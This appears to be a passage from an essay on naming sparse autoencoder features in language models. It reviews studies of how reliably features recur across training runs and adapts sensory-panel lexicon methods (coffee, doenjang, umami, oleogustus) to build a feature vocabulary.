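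### Why the matching rates differ

Other studies report very different rates. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Among nine SAEs for the smaller Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. By contrast, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, retrained a tiny SAE five times and matched 93% of its features. That SAE had only 15 features to cover all the types of reasoning step, and it was trained on activations averaged over whole sentences of a model's reasoning.

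*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. It compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

| Study | SAEs compared | Features matched |
|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | 15 features, different seeds | 93% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features, different seeds | about 75% |
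| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 features, different seeds | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features, different seeds | 30% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 50 million tokens against 500 million | 29% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 5 million tokens against 500 million | 2% |

The mean reappearance probability is also the share of features expected to match in another run, so the 75% is the same kind of figure as the rest. Part of the gap may come from stricter matching. Paulo and Belrose required both the encoder weights and the decoder directions to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and both had to match the feature to the same partner. They also allowed each feature only one partner, but this hardly matters, since both teams tried the alternative and got nearly the same matches.

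Dictionary size also matters, but not always in the same direction. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, which fits the high rate for 15 features. But when Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the dictionary from 16,384 features, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 and rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

The share of unstable features depends heavily on the type of SAE. With the older ReLU type, which has a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed $k$, fewer than 1% of the features for GPT-2 were unstable. However, those SAEs explained only 83% to 86% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the main TopK setup. With more training, the unstable share in the TopK SAEs fell, then levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. Shorter training can't explain why Paulo and Belrose found less overlap, because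 their SAEs for Pythia were trained on eight billion tokens, eight times as many as the 96 SAEs for GPT-2.

The figures from Ghosh and colleagues also show that SAEs with different features can perform similarly. With 25 to 50 million tokens, their SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, although most of their features had no close match in it. The experiment may even overstate how well features recur. In two of the three matched pairs they print, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random weights.

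They also show that a feature's best available partner may not match it. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder gave the same partner for 67% of features, but only 2% of features passed the 0.7 similarity threshold. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the first feature responded to medical words and its partner to mathematical expressions, code and lists. Ghosh and colleagues advise researchers to check reproducibility whenever they treat individual features as scientific objects. This applies to any feature that someone proposes to name, and a general matching rate can't replace that check.

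### Splitting and absorption

Even a feature that appears with every training seed may depend on the size of the dictionary. In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE, as when "mathematics" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". In absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short" and "small", because those words have features of their own.

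Sparsity encourages both problems. The word "Short" would ideally activate two features, one for its initial letter and one for the word itself. An SAE that folds the letter into the word's feature needs only one and incurs a smaller penalty, as the single feature did in the earlier toy case. Jin and colleagues reduce both problems by adding a penalty on similar features that share a concept between them.

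*A is for Absorption* (2024) detects splitting with a probe, a simple classifier that uses a fixed number of SAE features to recognise words starting with a given letter. Adding a second feature clearly improved the probe for "L", a sign that the SAE had split the concept, but made little difference for "N". Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption.

When Gerasimov and colleagues made an SAE sparser by lowering $k$ from 80 to 32, the share of unstable features fell from 12% to 5%. Greater sparsity can therefore help features reappear, but it can also leave more gaps in them. If a feature fires on other words that start with S but not on "short", the name "starts with S" is inaccurate no matter how reliably the feature reappears, so the definition has to include the exceptions.

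Leask and colleagues tested whether features in large dictionaries are basic units by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of one with 49,152 features. The second SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into components for science, famous people and Germany, among others. Across the dictionary, the components explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so describing a feature only as a compound of simpler terms would leave much of it out. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. A name therefore applies at a chosen level of detail, and its definition should identify the SAE that the feature came from.

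### The same feature in different phrases

A feature can also switch on or off within a single SAE as the wording around a concept changes. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the features active on a noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding adjectives typically silenced between 20% and 60% of the noun's features, and the loss grew as the number of adjectives increased to five. If features simply added up, an adjective would bring in new features without silencing the noun's.

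Absorption could explain some of this, but SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed much the same pattern. Some of the loss may also be legitimate, since a feature for nouns directly after "a" should be inactive when an adjective comes between them. Many of the lost features had been active on the same word at earlier layers, and in the main model about 80% of these had faded to just below the threshold for counting as active, with values on the noun close to zero rather than strongly negative. These figures concern one SAE's response to different inputs, so they aren't comparable with the matching rates between seeds. But they mean that someone naming a feature should check it in several phrasings before concluding that the concept is absent whenever the feature is inactive.

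### Plausible labels for random networks

A feature may have a convincing label even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping only the average and spread of each weight matrix. They had a language model label 100 features per SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The scores differed more for the smallest models.

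The explanation is probably that a random network still turns each token into a consistent pattern, which an SAE can learn to recognise. The label "the word 'the'" would then accurately describe a property of the input, but not anything the network had learned. Two results support this explanation. The scores fell to about chance when Heap and colleagues gave tokens a fresh random pattern at every occurrence. Features from random networks also tended to respond to one or a few distinct tokens, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. Heap and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs learn something more from trained models, but they argue that average label scores can't show it.

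Recurrence is better evidence than a high label score that a feature reflects learning. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that labels could still score highly, but most of the stable features disappeared. They tested only one model this way, so the result doesn't prove that every stable feature reflects learning. Anyone naming a feature should still compare it with features from a copy of the model with random weights, especially if the feature responds to a single token.

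### Recurrence before a name

These results support requiring evidence that a feature recurs before coining a word for it. One workable test would be to train five more SAEs with new seeds and require a match in at least four. If the runs are independent, a feature with a reappearance probability of 0.95 would pass about 98% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.05 would almost never pass. A feature with a probability of 0.5 would pass 19% of the time, but few features in GPT-2 were in that middle range. Researchers would still have to decide whether a feature that passes is worth naming.

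One objection is that the rule would discard rare features that matter. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87, but its closest partner in another run was almost unrelated to it. Leask and colleagues found a feature for "make sure" in an SAE with 1,536 features but nothing similar in one with 768. The smaller SAE's reconstructions were markedly worse on texts where that feature was active, so it had missed real information. The finding that unstable features have little effect doesn't answer the objection, because it is an average over ordinary text. A feature that is active on one token in a million would barely change that average, even if it were decisive on that token.

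The objection is correct that an unstable feature may be important, but it is mistaken in equating rarity across training runs with rarity across texts. Reappearance probability is measured across training runs, and a feature active on very few texts can still appear in every run. Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched features that were active more often than features shared by all nine SAEs. If a feature is missing from other runs because their dictionaries are too small, larger dictionaries should recover it. If other runs divide the same region differently, a test of the subspace should show that. Researchers can also test how a direction affects the model's output, whether or not another SAE contains it.

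A feature that fails all these tests can still be worth investigating. Until someone finds it again, researchers can discuss it using its catalogue number and a full description, which won't lead people with other dictionaries to expect it in theirs.

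## Generating a lexicon: from free description to agreed terms

Once researchers know that a feature recurs, they need words for it. A labelling model usually labels one feature at a time and keeps the first phrase it generates. Members of a sensory panel instead consider a whole range of samples together, and spend much of their time comparing, merging and discarding the words they have proposed.

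### From samples to candidate terms

Panelists can only find words for what they have tasted, so the choice of samples comes first. A study that compares a few cultivars or recipes may need no more than 4 to 15 samples, according to Suwonsichon. A general lexicon for a type of food needs many more, and Suwonsichon treats general lexicons built from 5 to 14 samples as "initial" versions that later samples may well extend. The panel can taste a representative subset of the available products. For one soy sauce lexicon, analysts screened 116 products and gave the panel 20 that covered the variety of flavours.

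Panelists then describe the samples in their own words. The panel pools the descriptions, merges terms that mean the same thing, writes a definition for each remaining term and attaches reference samples. It tests the terms on the food again and drops those that are redundant or only express liking. The panel repeats this cycle until new samples bring no new terms.

Ideally, panelists write their first descriptions alone, because an early suggestion can sway a group. In *Construction of a Generic and Evolutive Wheel and Lexicon of Food Textures*, Bondu, Salles and colleagues (2022) asked twelve experts to sort 172 texture concepts into categories. The researchers suggested a category for 148 of the concepts, and 80% of the experts accepted the suggestion in 130 cases (88%). Without a suggestion, the experts reached the same level of agreement on only 11 of the other 24 (46%). The comparison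 is imperfect, because the researchers had left those 24 open when no category was obvious, but they acknowledge that their suggestions could have influenced the experts. A machine-written label could similarly influence someone who reads it before looking at a feature's examples.

In the same project, Bondu and colleagues collected 343 texture words, mostly from published lexicons, and merged those with the same meaning, which left the 172 concepts. They named each concept after the synonym that appeared most often in the literature, so they chose "sticky" over "adhesive". They also split "soft" into two entries because it can mean either smooth to the touch or easy to compress.

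### What makes a term usable

Suwonsichon lists criteria for a finished lexicon. The set of terms must be complete, covering all the differences between products. Each term must also be non-hedonic (it describes the food, not how much the taster likes it), singular (it refers to one characteristic, not a blend of several), and non-redundant (it doesn't repeat another term).

| Criterion | A failure in food | A comparable failure for features |
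|---|---|---|
| Complete | A black walnut lexicon based on seven cultivars lacked "banana-like", which a later team added after examining three more | A set of labels for grammar features has no term for plural nouns in algebra |
| Non-hedonic | "Delicious" | "Creepy text" |
| Singular | "Spongy", which can refer to moisture, density, chewiness or elasticity | "Formal", which can refer to vocabulary, grammar or layout |
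| Non-redundant | "Sticky" and "adhesive" | "Promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" |

McCann found the last pair among real labels, and the other feature examples are illustrations.

The rule against hedonic terms needs some adjustment for features. In food tasting, these terms describe the taster's reaction. But a text can itself express approval or disgust, and a feature can respond to that, as OpenAI's sentiment neuron did. "Praise for a product" therefore describes the text, while "creepy text" only reports how a labeller felt.

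### How a panel built the coffee lexicon

*Development of a "living" lexicon for descriptive sensory analysis of brewed coffee* (Chambers, Sanchez and colleagues, 2016) describes the process in unusual detail. Five highly trained panelists at Kansas State University developed the terms, and the project used 105 coffees from 14 countries, divided into four sets.

| Set | Coffees | Purpose | New terms |
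|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 from one region of Colombia | Start the list | 74 |
| 2 | 45 commercial coffees | Broaden it | 7 |
| 3 | 27 speciality coffees | Find unusual notes | 29 |
| 4 | 20 from another region of Colombia | Validate it | – |

(The 29 counts each term once, although the panel added several of them for both aroma and flavour.)

In the first phase, the researchers proposed terms from earlier studies, and the panelists added their own, including some for notes they remembered from other coffees. They discussed each term, its definition and its references until everyone agreed. Some words from earlier coffee lexicons were excluded because they were vague, overlapped with other terms or suggested pleasantness.

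In the second phase, the panel extended the list using sets 2 and 3. A consultant brought an existing commercial lexicon to the sessions on set 2, which led to additions such as "skunky" and "papery". For set 3, the researchers told panelists to ignore the list and write down anything new. They also asked about texture and amplitude, their term for overall qualities such as how full or well blended the coffee seems. These two areas supplied eight of the 29 additions. Outside coffee experts recommended a group of acids, so not every term began as a panelist's description. The list then had 110 terms.

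Panelists at first scored "roasted" on a single scale from light to dark. But a dark roast has caramelised and burnt notes that a light roast lacks, so it isn't just a stronger version of the same flavour. The final lexicon therefore has separate terms, "roasted" and "dark roast", each with its own intensity scale. People could make the same mistake when labelling a feature by its activation strength. If weak activations come from one kind of text and strong activations from another, a single scale such as "slightly formal to very formal" would misdescribe the feature.

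Chambers and colleagues arranged the terms in a tree with up to three levels. "Fruity" divides into groups such as "citrus fruit", which divides into lemon, lime, grapefruit and orange. A panelist who notices a fruity note but can't identify the fruit can still correctly use "fruity". The same arrangement would suit features that split as dictionaries grow. For example, "mathematics" could stay in use as the parent of "algebra" and "geometry".

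The third phase tested the lexicon on the 20 coffees in set 4. Six trained panelists scored 35 terms for every coffee and ticked any others they noticed, which brought the number in use to 50. Their scores separated the coffees, even though all came from the same small area. This is good evidence that the vocabulary as a whole can capture fine differences, but weaker evidence for the individual terms, because the scores for many of them rose and fell together. For example, "burnt", "acrid", "ashy", "smoky" and "pungent" were all associated with the same two coffees. A much shorter list might have separated the samples just as well.

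The fourth phase was choosing terms for particular uses, because Chambers and colleagues considered it "absurd" to score all 110 every time. A company might track 30 terms and let panelists add "blueberry" when they notice it in an Ethiopian coffee. World Coffee Research planned to screen more than 800 coffee varieties and wanted a short list suited to that task.

Chambers and colleagues call the lexicon "living" because they expect others to add terms when new coffees require them. A vocabulary for features would also need new terms, since researchers keep training new models and dictionaries. Adding terms is fairly harmless, but changing an old definition could lead someone reading an earlier paper to apply the new meaning to the old word. A feature lexicon would therefore need dated versions.

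### When to stop

Hwang and colleagues, who developed the lexicon for the soybean paste *doenjang*, generated and merged terms until they had smelled all 81 pastes and were finding no new relevant aromas. They kept a term only if the panel found it recognisable, relevant to *doenjang* and distinct enough from the others.

Hwang and colleagues then gave the panel 12 of the pastes again, without saying that these were repeats. The panelists used 40 of the 80 terms and needed no new ones. That result was almost inevitable, because the panel had built the list from those same pastes. Hwang and colleagues describe the check as internal and recommend a test with newly collected samples.

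Even fresh samples give limited assurance if there are few of them. Suppose that a share $p$ of all products has a characteristic the lexicon doesn't cover. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen new samples all lack it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 5% of products have the characteristic, the chance that 12 fresh samples all lack it is $0.95^{12}$, or 54%. It takes 59 samples to bring that chance below 5%. For a pattern found in one of every thousand texts that activate a feature, the same standard requires about 3,000 texts. People couldn't read that many for each feature, but a language model could search them and pass on those that the current definition fails to cover.

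The calculation assumes that the new samples come from the whole range of products. In the coffee panel's work, 45 commercial coffees yielded only seven new terms, but 27 speciality coffees then yielded 29 more, so the low count from the commercial coffees did not mean that the list was nearly complete. Part of the increase came from the instruction to look for new terms and from the questions about texture and amplitude. Likewise, if a run of web pages yielded no new terms for features, that would be little evidence that the list covered code, poetry or other languages.

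### Tastes without a name: umami and oleogustus

Food panels rarely coin words. Most of the 80 *doenjang* terms name things that have the smell, such as "crayon", "playdough" and "canned tuna", and each is defined only as the aroma associated with that thing. This works as long as something familiar shares the characteristic. Researchers coined "umami" and "oleogustus" for two proposed basic tastes that had no such everyday name.

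The Japanese chemist Kikunae Ikeda noticed the first of these in tomatoes, cheese, asparagus and meat, and later in soup stock made from *kombu*, a seaweed. In his paper on glutamate, quoted by the Science History Institute, he called it "a common and yet absolutely singular taste" and said that it was not sweet, sour, salty or bitter. In 1908 he extracted glutamic acid from *kombu*. The acid itself is sour, but neutralising it gave monosodium glutamate (MSG), which had the taste he was looking for. He called the taste *umami*, literally "palatable taste". The review *The flavor-enhancing action of glutamate and its mechanism involving the notion of kokumi* says he used the name before he knew what caused the taste, while *Umami the Fifth Basic Taste* says he gave it to the taste of MSG. Either way, the claim that umami was distinct rested at first on one careful taster's judgment.

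Stronger evidence that umami is a distinct taste came after it was named. Hartley, Liem and Keast (2019), in *Umami as an 'Alimentary' Taste*, review studies that mapped tastes by similarity and placed umami apart from the other four, as well as the discovery of taste receptors that respond to glutamate. But they also report that, in three studies, between 21% and 28% of participants had trouble telling MSG from table salt at the same concentration. These people seem to taste mainly the sodium in MSG. Researchers have no settled terms for umami and have described it as meaty, savoury, brothy, mouth-filling and delicious. Hartley and colleagues question whether it belongs with the four classic tastes and propose a separate class, "alimentary" tastes. Some people still can't reliably recognise what the word refers to, even though it is used around the world and Ikeda tied it to a pure substance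 that anyone can buy.

Researchers tested whether the taste of fat was distinct before they named it. Running, Craig and Mattes (2015), in *Oleogustus*, had candidate chemicals (the fatty acids that break away from fats) and evidence of receptors that detect them, but no evidence that people perceive these acids as a separate taste. They couldn't just ask people, who have no familiar words for it, according to Purdue University's *Research confirms fat is sixth taste; names it oleogustus* (2015).

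Running and colleagues instead asked participants to sort samples into groups by "quality or type" of sensation, and avoided the word "taste" in their instructions. Each person could make any number of groups, and then repeatedly combined the two most similar until only two were left. Participants wore nose clips, and the researchers matched the thickness of the fatty mixtures to that of a tasteless one. Only people who could tell one of the fatty acids from a tasteless sample took part, which excluded about a third of those screened for the first experiment.

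The researchers turned the groupings into a map on which samples that people often put together lie close to each other. They redrew the map 500 times from random selections of the participants, so that each sample became a cloud of 500 points, and divided the map into 900 squares. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of two samples' points in square $i$, the overlap between them is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{900}\sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

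It is 1 if the two clouds are spread over the squares in the same way and 0 if they share no square.

In the first experiment, 48 people sorted sweet, salty, sour, bitter, umami and fatty samples. They grouped the two long-chain fatty acids, oleic and linoleic, together, with an overlap of 88%, but linoleic acid also overlapped by 71% with bitter quinine. The overlap with quinine might have meant that fat simply tasted bitter, or that people had sorted the tastes they knew and put the remaining unpleasant samples in one pile.

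A second experiment separated these explanations by giving 54 people seven bitter samples alongside the fatty acids. This time linoleic acid overlapped with the two quinine samples by only 4% and 6%, while its overlap with oleic acid was still 86%. The unfamiliar sensation had seemed like a familiar one until participants had enough close alternatives to compare. A model feature can be mistaken for a familiar concept in the same way, so a sorting test for a feature needs to include texts from its near neighbours.

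The clouds show how much a sample's average position depends on who took part, and they shrink as the number of participants grows. Two samples can therefore have almost no overlap even if a fair number of individuals group them together, so the percentages don't measure how many people confused the two.

After showing that the sensation was distinct, Running and colleagues looked for a name. They rejected "fatty" because people associate it with texture and because the taste alone is unpleasant. They also rejected "pinguis", a Latin word that writers had used for fattiness since the sixteenth century, because it doesn't refer specifically to taste. They chose "oleogustus", from Latin roots for oil and taste.

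Eleven years later the name is in use, but whether oleogustus is a basic taste is still unsettled. *Beyond basic taste* (Ameer, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) separates it from fatty mouthfeel, as the name's inventors wanted, and rates the evidence for its mechanism as "debated". The paper lists its descriptors as "rancid-like, fatty, thick". "Fatty" and "thick" bring back the association with texture that the new name was meant to avoid.

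The order that Running and colleagues followed works better for features. Sorting texts takes little effort and needs no agreed vocabulary, so a panel can find out whether a feature is distinct to human readers before anyone learns a word for it. Ikeda's provisional name let people talk about the taste while he was still investigating it, but people can refer to a feature by its catalogue number.

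### Private words on a shared map

Not every sensory method requires an agreed vocabulary. In free-choice profiling, each panelist makes up a private list of terms and rates every sample on it. A statistical procedure called generalised Procrustes analysis then aligns the results. Let $X_k$ be the table of ratings from panelist $k$, with a row for each sample and a column for each private term, after subtracting the average of each column and adding empty columns so that all the tables have the same width. The procedure looks for a rotation $R_k$ and a stretching factor $s_k$ for each of the $K$ panelists that make this sum as small as possible:

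$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|s_k X_k R_k - G\right\|^2$$

Here $G$ is the average of the transformed tables, which serves as the common map of the samples. A further condition keeps the factors $s_k$ from all shrinking to zero.

Suppose one panelist rates three coffees 2, 4 and 6 for "barnyard" and another rates them 1, 2 and 3 for "leather". Subtracting each panelist's average gives −2, 0, 2 and −1, 0, 1. Doubling the second set makes it identical to the first, so the panelists may be using different words for the same smell. They may instead be noticing two smells that happened to increase together in these coffees. To find out which, the panel would need a coffee with one smell and not the other.

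Free-choice profiling avoids most of the discussion that a lexicon requires, and no dominant panelist can impose a word on the rest. But it produces a map, which someone who wasn't on the panel can't use to describe a new sample. For feature labelling, it would work better as a way to check whether labellers perceive similar distinctions. If they rate the same texts using their own terms and their maps match, they only need to agree on words, but if the maps differ, a shared word would hide the disagreement.

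### A vocabulary for an image generator

The nearest precedent for a lexicon of model features is *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021). The model was BigGAN, an image generator of a type called a generative adversarial network (GAN), which had learned to produce pictures of places. It turns a list of numbers $z$ into an image. Adding a fixed direction $d$ to $z$ changes the image, for instance by covering the ground with snow. The directions came from a search rather than an SAE, and people saw what each direction did to the output rather than what activated it.

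The researchers generated 20 directions for each of 64 starting points, 1,280 in all, and applied each one to images of a cottage, a kitchen, a lake and a medina (an outdoor marketplace). Online workers saw each image before and after the change and described the difference in a sentence or two. At six cents each, the 5,120 descriptions cost about $307. Software corrected the spelling, reduced words to their basic forms and marked whether something had been added or removed. One description for the cottage became "snow, sky, electric, blue, eerie, dark, cloud, cold". The cleaned descriptions contained 2,800 different terms, of which 1,372 occurred more than once.

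Each description mixed several changes, so Schwettmann and colleagues used a regression to estimate what each word contributed. They assumed that the direction for "tall red building" is roughly the sum of directions for "tall", "red" and "building". Let $W$ be a table with a row for each description and a column for each word, containing 1 where the description includes the word and 0 elsewhere. Let $D$ be a table whose rows are the directions that people described. The unknown table $E$ has a row for each word, which is that word's direction. The regression finds the $E$ that minimises

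$$\|WE - D\|_F^2 + \lambda\|E\|_F^2$$

The notation $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ means the sum of the squares of all the entries. The first term is the error in rebuilding the described directions from their words. The second keeps the entries of $E$ small, so that a word used only once or twice doesn't receive an extreme direction. Schwettmann and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100. This kind of calculation, called ridge regression, has an exact solution:

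$$E = (W^\top W + \lambda I)^{-1}W^\top D$$

Suppose one person describes the direction (1, 0) as "snow", another describes (0, 1) as "dark", and a third describes (1, 1) as "snow, dark". With $\lambda$ at zero, the solution separates the two words, assigning (1, 0) to "snow" and (0, 1) to "dark", which also accounts for the third description. A positive $\lambda$ shrinks the two directions and blends them slightly.

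The method can only recover words that people already use, because the columns of $W$ are the words in the descriptions. If the researchers added a column for an invented word, "glim", it would contain only zeros because nobody wrote "glim", and for any positive $\lambda$ the formula would give it the direction (0, 0). If the generator made a change that people could see but had no word for, they would describe it with the nearest words they had, perhaps "eerie" or "cold". The regression would then divide the change among those words or leave part of it unexplained. A direction that its words fail to rebuild, even after allowing for the penalty, is a candidate for a new term, although careless descriptions would cause the same failure.

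To test the vocabulary, new participants saw an image and four changed versions and picked the one that matched a word. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Participants were right 66% of the time when the word's direction came from the same type of scene, but only 39% when it came from another type, such as a kitchen word tested on lakes. In a third test, the researchers averaged the directions of two words, and participants had to find the image that showed both. They succeeded 44% of the time, although two of the three wrong images showed one of the two words. This is some evidence that terms tied to directions can combine like ordinary words. Success also varied by type of word. Among the most frequent terms, participants were right 79% of the time for qualities such as colours, 64% for objects, and 47% for words about size or position.

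A sensory panel would have discussed the terms on the list, which nobody in this project did. "Lighter" and "brighter" remained separate entries for kitchens, and a panel would have asked whether "eerie" and "festive" describe the image or the viewer. When ten people described the same direction, their descriptions shared fewer exact words than descriptions of randomly chosen directions did, but were slightly closer in meaning. A panel's merging step is meant to combine different words for similar perceptions.

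### Adapting the steps to features

A *doenjang* panel begins with pastes and decides which characteristics deserve terms. With an SAE, the texts correspond to the pastes and the features to the characteristics, but the SAE has already fixed the features, so the labellers have to find terms that match them. The steps of lexicon generation could still apply if they account for this difference, but this is a proposal that nobody has tried yet.

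The samples for a feature should cover its whole activation range and several kinds of writing, and should include texts that activate its near neighbours. Several labellers would then describe the feature separately, without seeing a machine-written label.

Merging terms has to work differently for model features than it does on a food panel. When a food panel merges two terms, it decides that the difference between them doesn't matter. If labellers merge the terms for two features, the features remain separate but share a description, which is a descriptive collision. Labellers should freely merge two descriptions of the same feature, but give two features the same term only if people who see examples of both can't tell them apart. Even then, the entry should keep both catalogue numbers, since the features may affect the model's output differently.

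Labellers can also test whether two phrases can be merged. Suppose one labeller writes "going back" and another writes "reversal of direction". A third person, or a language model, applies each phrase to the same hundred new texts. If both phrases match nearly the same texts, the labellers can use either. Otherwise, the texts that match only one phrase can show them which phrase fits the feature better, or what the definition still needs to specify.

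Singularity is harder to achieve. A food panel can divide "spongy" into moisture and elasticity, but labellers can't divide a feature that responds to two unrelated things. A singular term would leave out one of them, so labellers can either give the feature a two-part definition or leave it unnamed until a different SAE separates the two.

The last step, stopping when new samples add nothing, also needs a different count. A food panel counts new terms, but labellers of a single feature need to count how many fresh texts require a change to the definition. They should set some texts aside for this, so that they don't repeat the *doenjang* panel's check on familiar samples.

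### Forms of name

This process will give most features an ordinary phrase as a name, which is the best result when the phrase is short and accurate. There are four main forms of name for the rest. The feature that Templeton and colleagues found for the word "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges can illustrate them.

| Form | Example | What a newcomer can guess | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
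| Arbitrary string | "dorvel" | Nothing | Nobody can use it without being taught |
| Compound | "namebridge" | The topic and part of the restriction | The parts suggest the wrong boundary |
| Marked familiar word | "bridge_M" | The topic | People ignore the mark |
| Bare identifier | A catalogue number | Where to look it up | It applies to only one dictionary |

"Oleogustus" is a compound that its inventors expected specialists to recognise as the name of a taste. "Fatty" and "thick" returned in later descriptions, which suggests that a careful compound doesn't keep old associations away for long. To Japanese speakers, "umami" contains a familiar word for "delicious", so it would fail the test for hedonic terms. It is also misleading, because MSG in plain water isn't pleasant. To most English speakers, "umami" was an arbitrary string that they had to learn from examples.

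Marked words, such as Hewitt and colleagues' "sentiment_M", are probably the easiest to remember, but they keep the original word's associations, and models may have trouble with familiar-looking words that have new definitions. People can remember only so many arbitrary strings, so these strings suit a few important features for which every familiar word is misleading.

Labellers can reasonably use the identifier until they have shown that the feature recurs and is distinct, and then try a compound name. Before adopting the compound, they can show it without a definition to people who have never seen the feature and ask which texts it should cover. Vague guesses do little harm, because the definition can correct them. But if many people confidently make the same wrong guess, the name will keep misleading readers who never look up the definition, and an arbitrary string would be safer.

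## Reference standards: fixing a term's meaning with examples

Defining an invented name in familiar words may not be enough if the concept is new to the reader. Hwang and colleagues' lexicon for soybean paste defines "meju" as the aroma of *meju* powder, which doesn't help a reader who has never smelled *meju*, a block of fermented soybeans. But the entry also names a brand of the powder, so that reader can smell it and then look for the same aroma in a paste.

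### References for qualities and references for scales

A food reference can show what a quality is like, how strong it is at a given score, or both. In *Descriptive Sensory Analysis of Gluten-Containing and Gluten-Free Chocolate Chip Cookies* (Ola, Hogan and Seo, 2025), seven experienced panelists developed 33 terms for cookies. Two of their entries appear below, along with the one for *meju*. Both lexicons use a 15-point scale.

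| Term | Definition | References and intensities |
|---|---|---|
| Meju | The aroma of *meju* powder | A named brand of fermented soybean powder = 3.5 |
| Amount of particles | The relative amount of particles in the mouth after up to ten chews | A cup of chocolate pudding with ½ teaspoon of cornmeal = 2.5; with 1 teaspoon = 6; with 1½ = 8; with 2 = 10 |
| Chocolate (aroma) | The aroma associated with chocolate | Saltine crackers = 2; apple sauce = 5; orange juice = 7.5; grape juice = 10 |

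The *meju* powder shows a quality at a single intensity. The puddings show a quality and also anchor the scale. Because only the cornmeal varies, panelists can tell which quality to notice.

Panelists rate the strength of chocolate in a cookie on a "universal aromatic scale", whose references contain no chocolate. They judge the strength of one note in each reference product, such as the cooked apple note in applesauce, and rate the chocolate by comparison. This works because everyone on the panel already knows what chocolate smells like, but a new concept needs references that show the quality itself.

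Panels often teach term matching and intensity rating separately. In *Sensory Evaluation of Effervescent Nutritional Supplements*, panelists first learned to match samples to terms, then rated intensity on a scale with a reference sample at each end.

### The trouble with defining by pointing

A sample has many properties, and a learner may attach the word to the wrong one. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein gives the example of someone who points to two nuts and says, "This is called 'two'." The listener might think "two" is the name of that particular group of nuts. Wittgenstein noted that pointing works better when the listener already knows what kind of word to expect, as in "this colour is called sepia". A lexicon's definition can provide that information, as when the word "aroma" in the entry for *meju* rules out the powder's colour and texture.

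In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing to more rabbits wouldn't show which meaning is right, because rabbit parts and a rabbit stage are present whenever a rabbit is.

More samples help when the possible meanings apply to different things. If the first rabbit was white, a brown one can show whether "gavagai" means "white". Quine's alternatives are harder to tell apart because they fit exactly the same occasions. This ambiguity is mostly harmless to someone who only wants to predict which texts activate a feature, since the remaining meanings all give the same predictions. It could still matter if two meanings fit the same texts in one collection but not in another. If a surname appears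 in the collection only as the name of one senator, a feature for the surname will look like a feature for the senator. Researchers can distinguish the two by testing the feature on a sentence about a baker with the same surname.

Food panelists have broadly similar noses and tongues, so they are likely to notice many of the same things in a sample, which rules out most strange interpretations. People who read a feature's activating examples, however, can't assume that the model responds to the same things they notice.

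### How near misses narrow the meaning

A near miss is a text that closely resembles a feature's activating examples but doesn't activate the feature. Many near misses activate a similar feature instead. A labeller who sees a feature activate on "the roots of the equation" might consider four meanings: plural nouns, mathematics, phrases with "of", and plural nouns in mathematics.

| Text | Feature | Meaning it rules out |
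|---|---|---|
| "the roots of the equation" | Active | None |
| "two parallel lines never meet" | Active | Phrases with "of" |
| "the carrots in the pan" | Inactive | Plural nouns |
| "the root of the equation" | Inactive | Mathematics |

Varied activating texts rule out meanings that are too narrow, and near misses rule out meanings that are too broad. In this example, only "plural nouns in mathematics" is left, but the labeller may not have thought of every possibility. Roots and lines are also abstract, so the feature could respond to plural nouns for abstract things, which the labeller could test with "The rumours about the mayor".

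Writing near misses is also much more efficient than looking for them in random texts. If only one text in a thousand mentions mathematics without a plural noun, a labeller might read thousands of texts before finding one, but could write "the root of the equation" in a few seconds.

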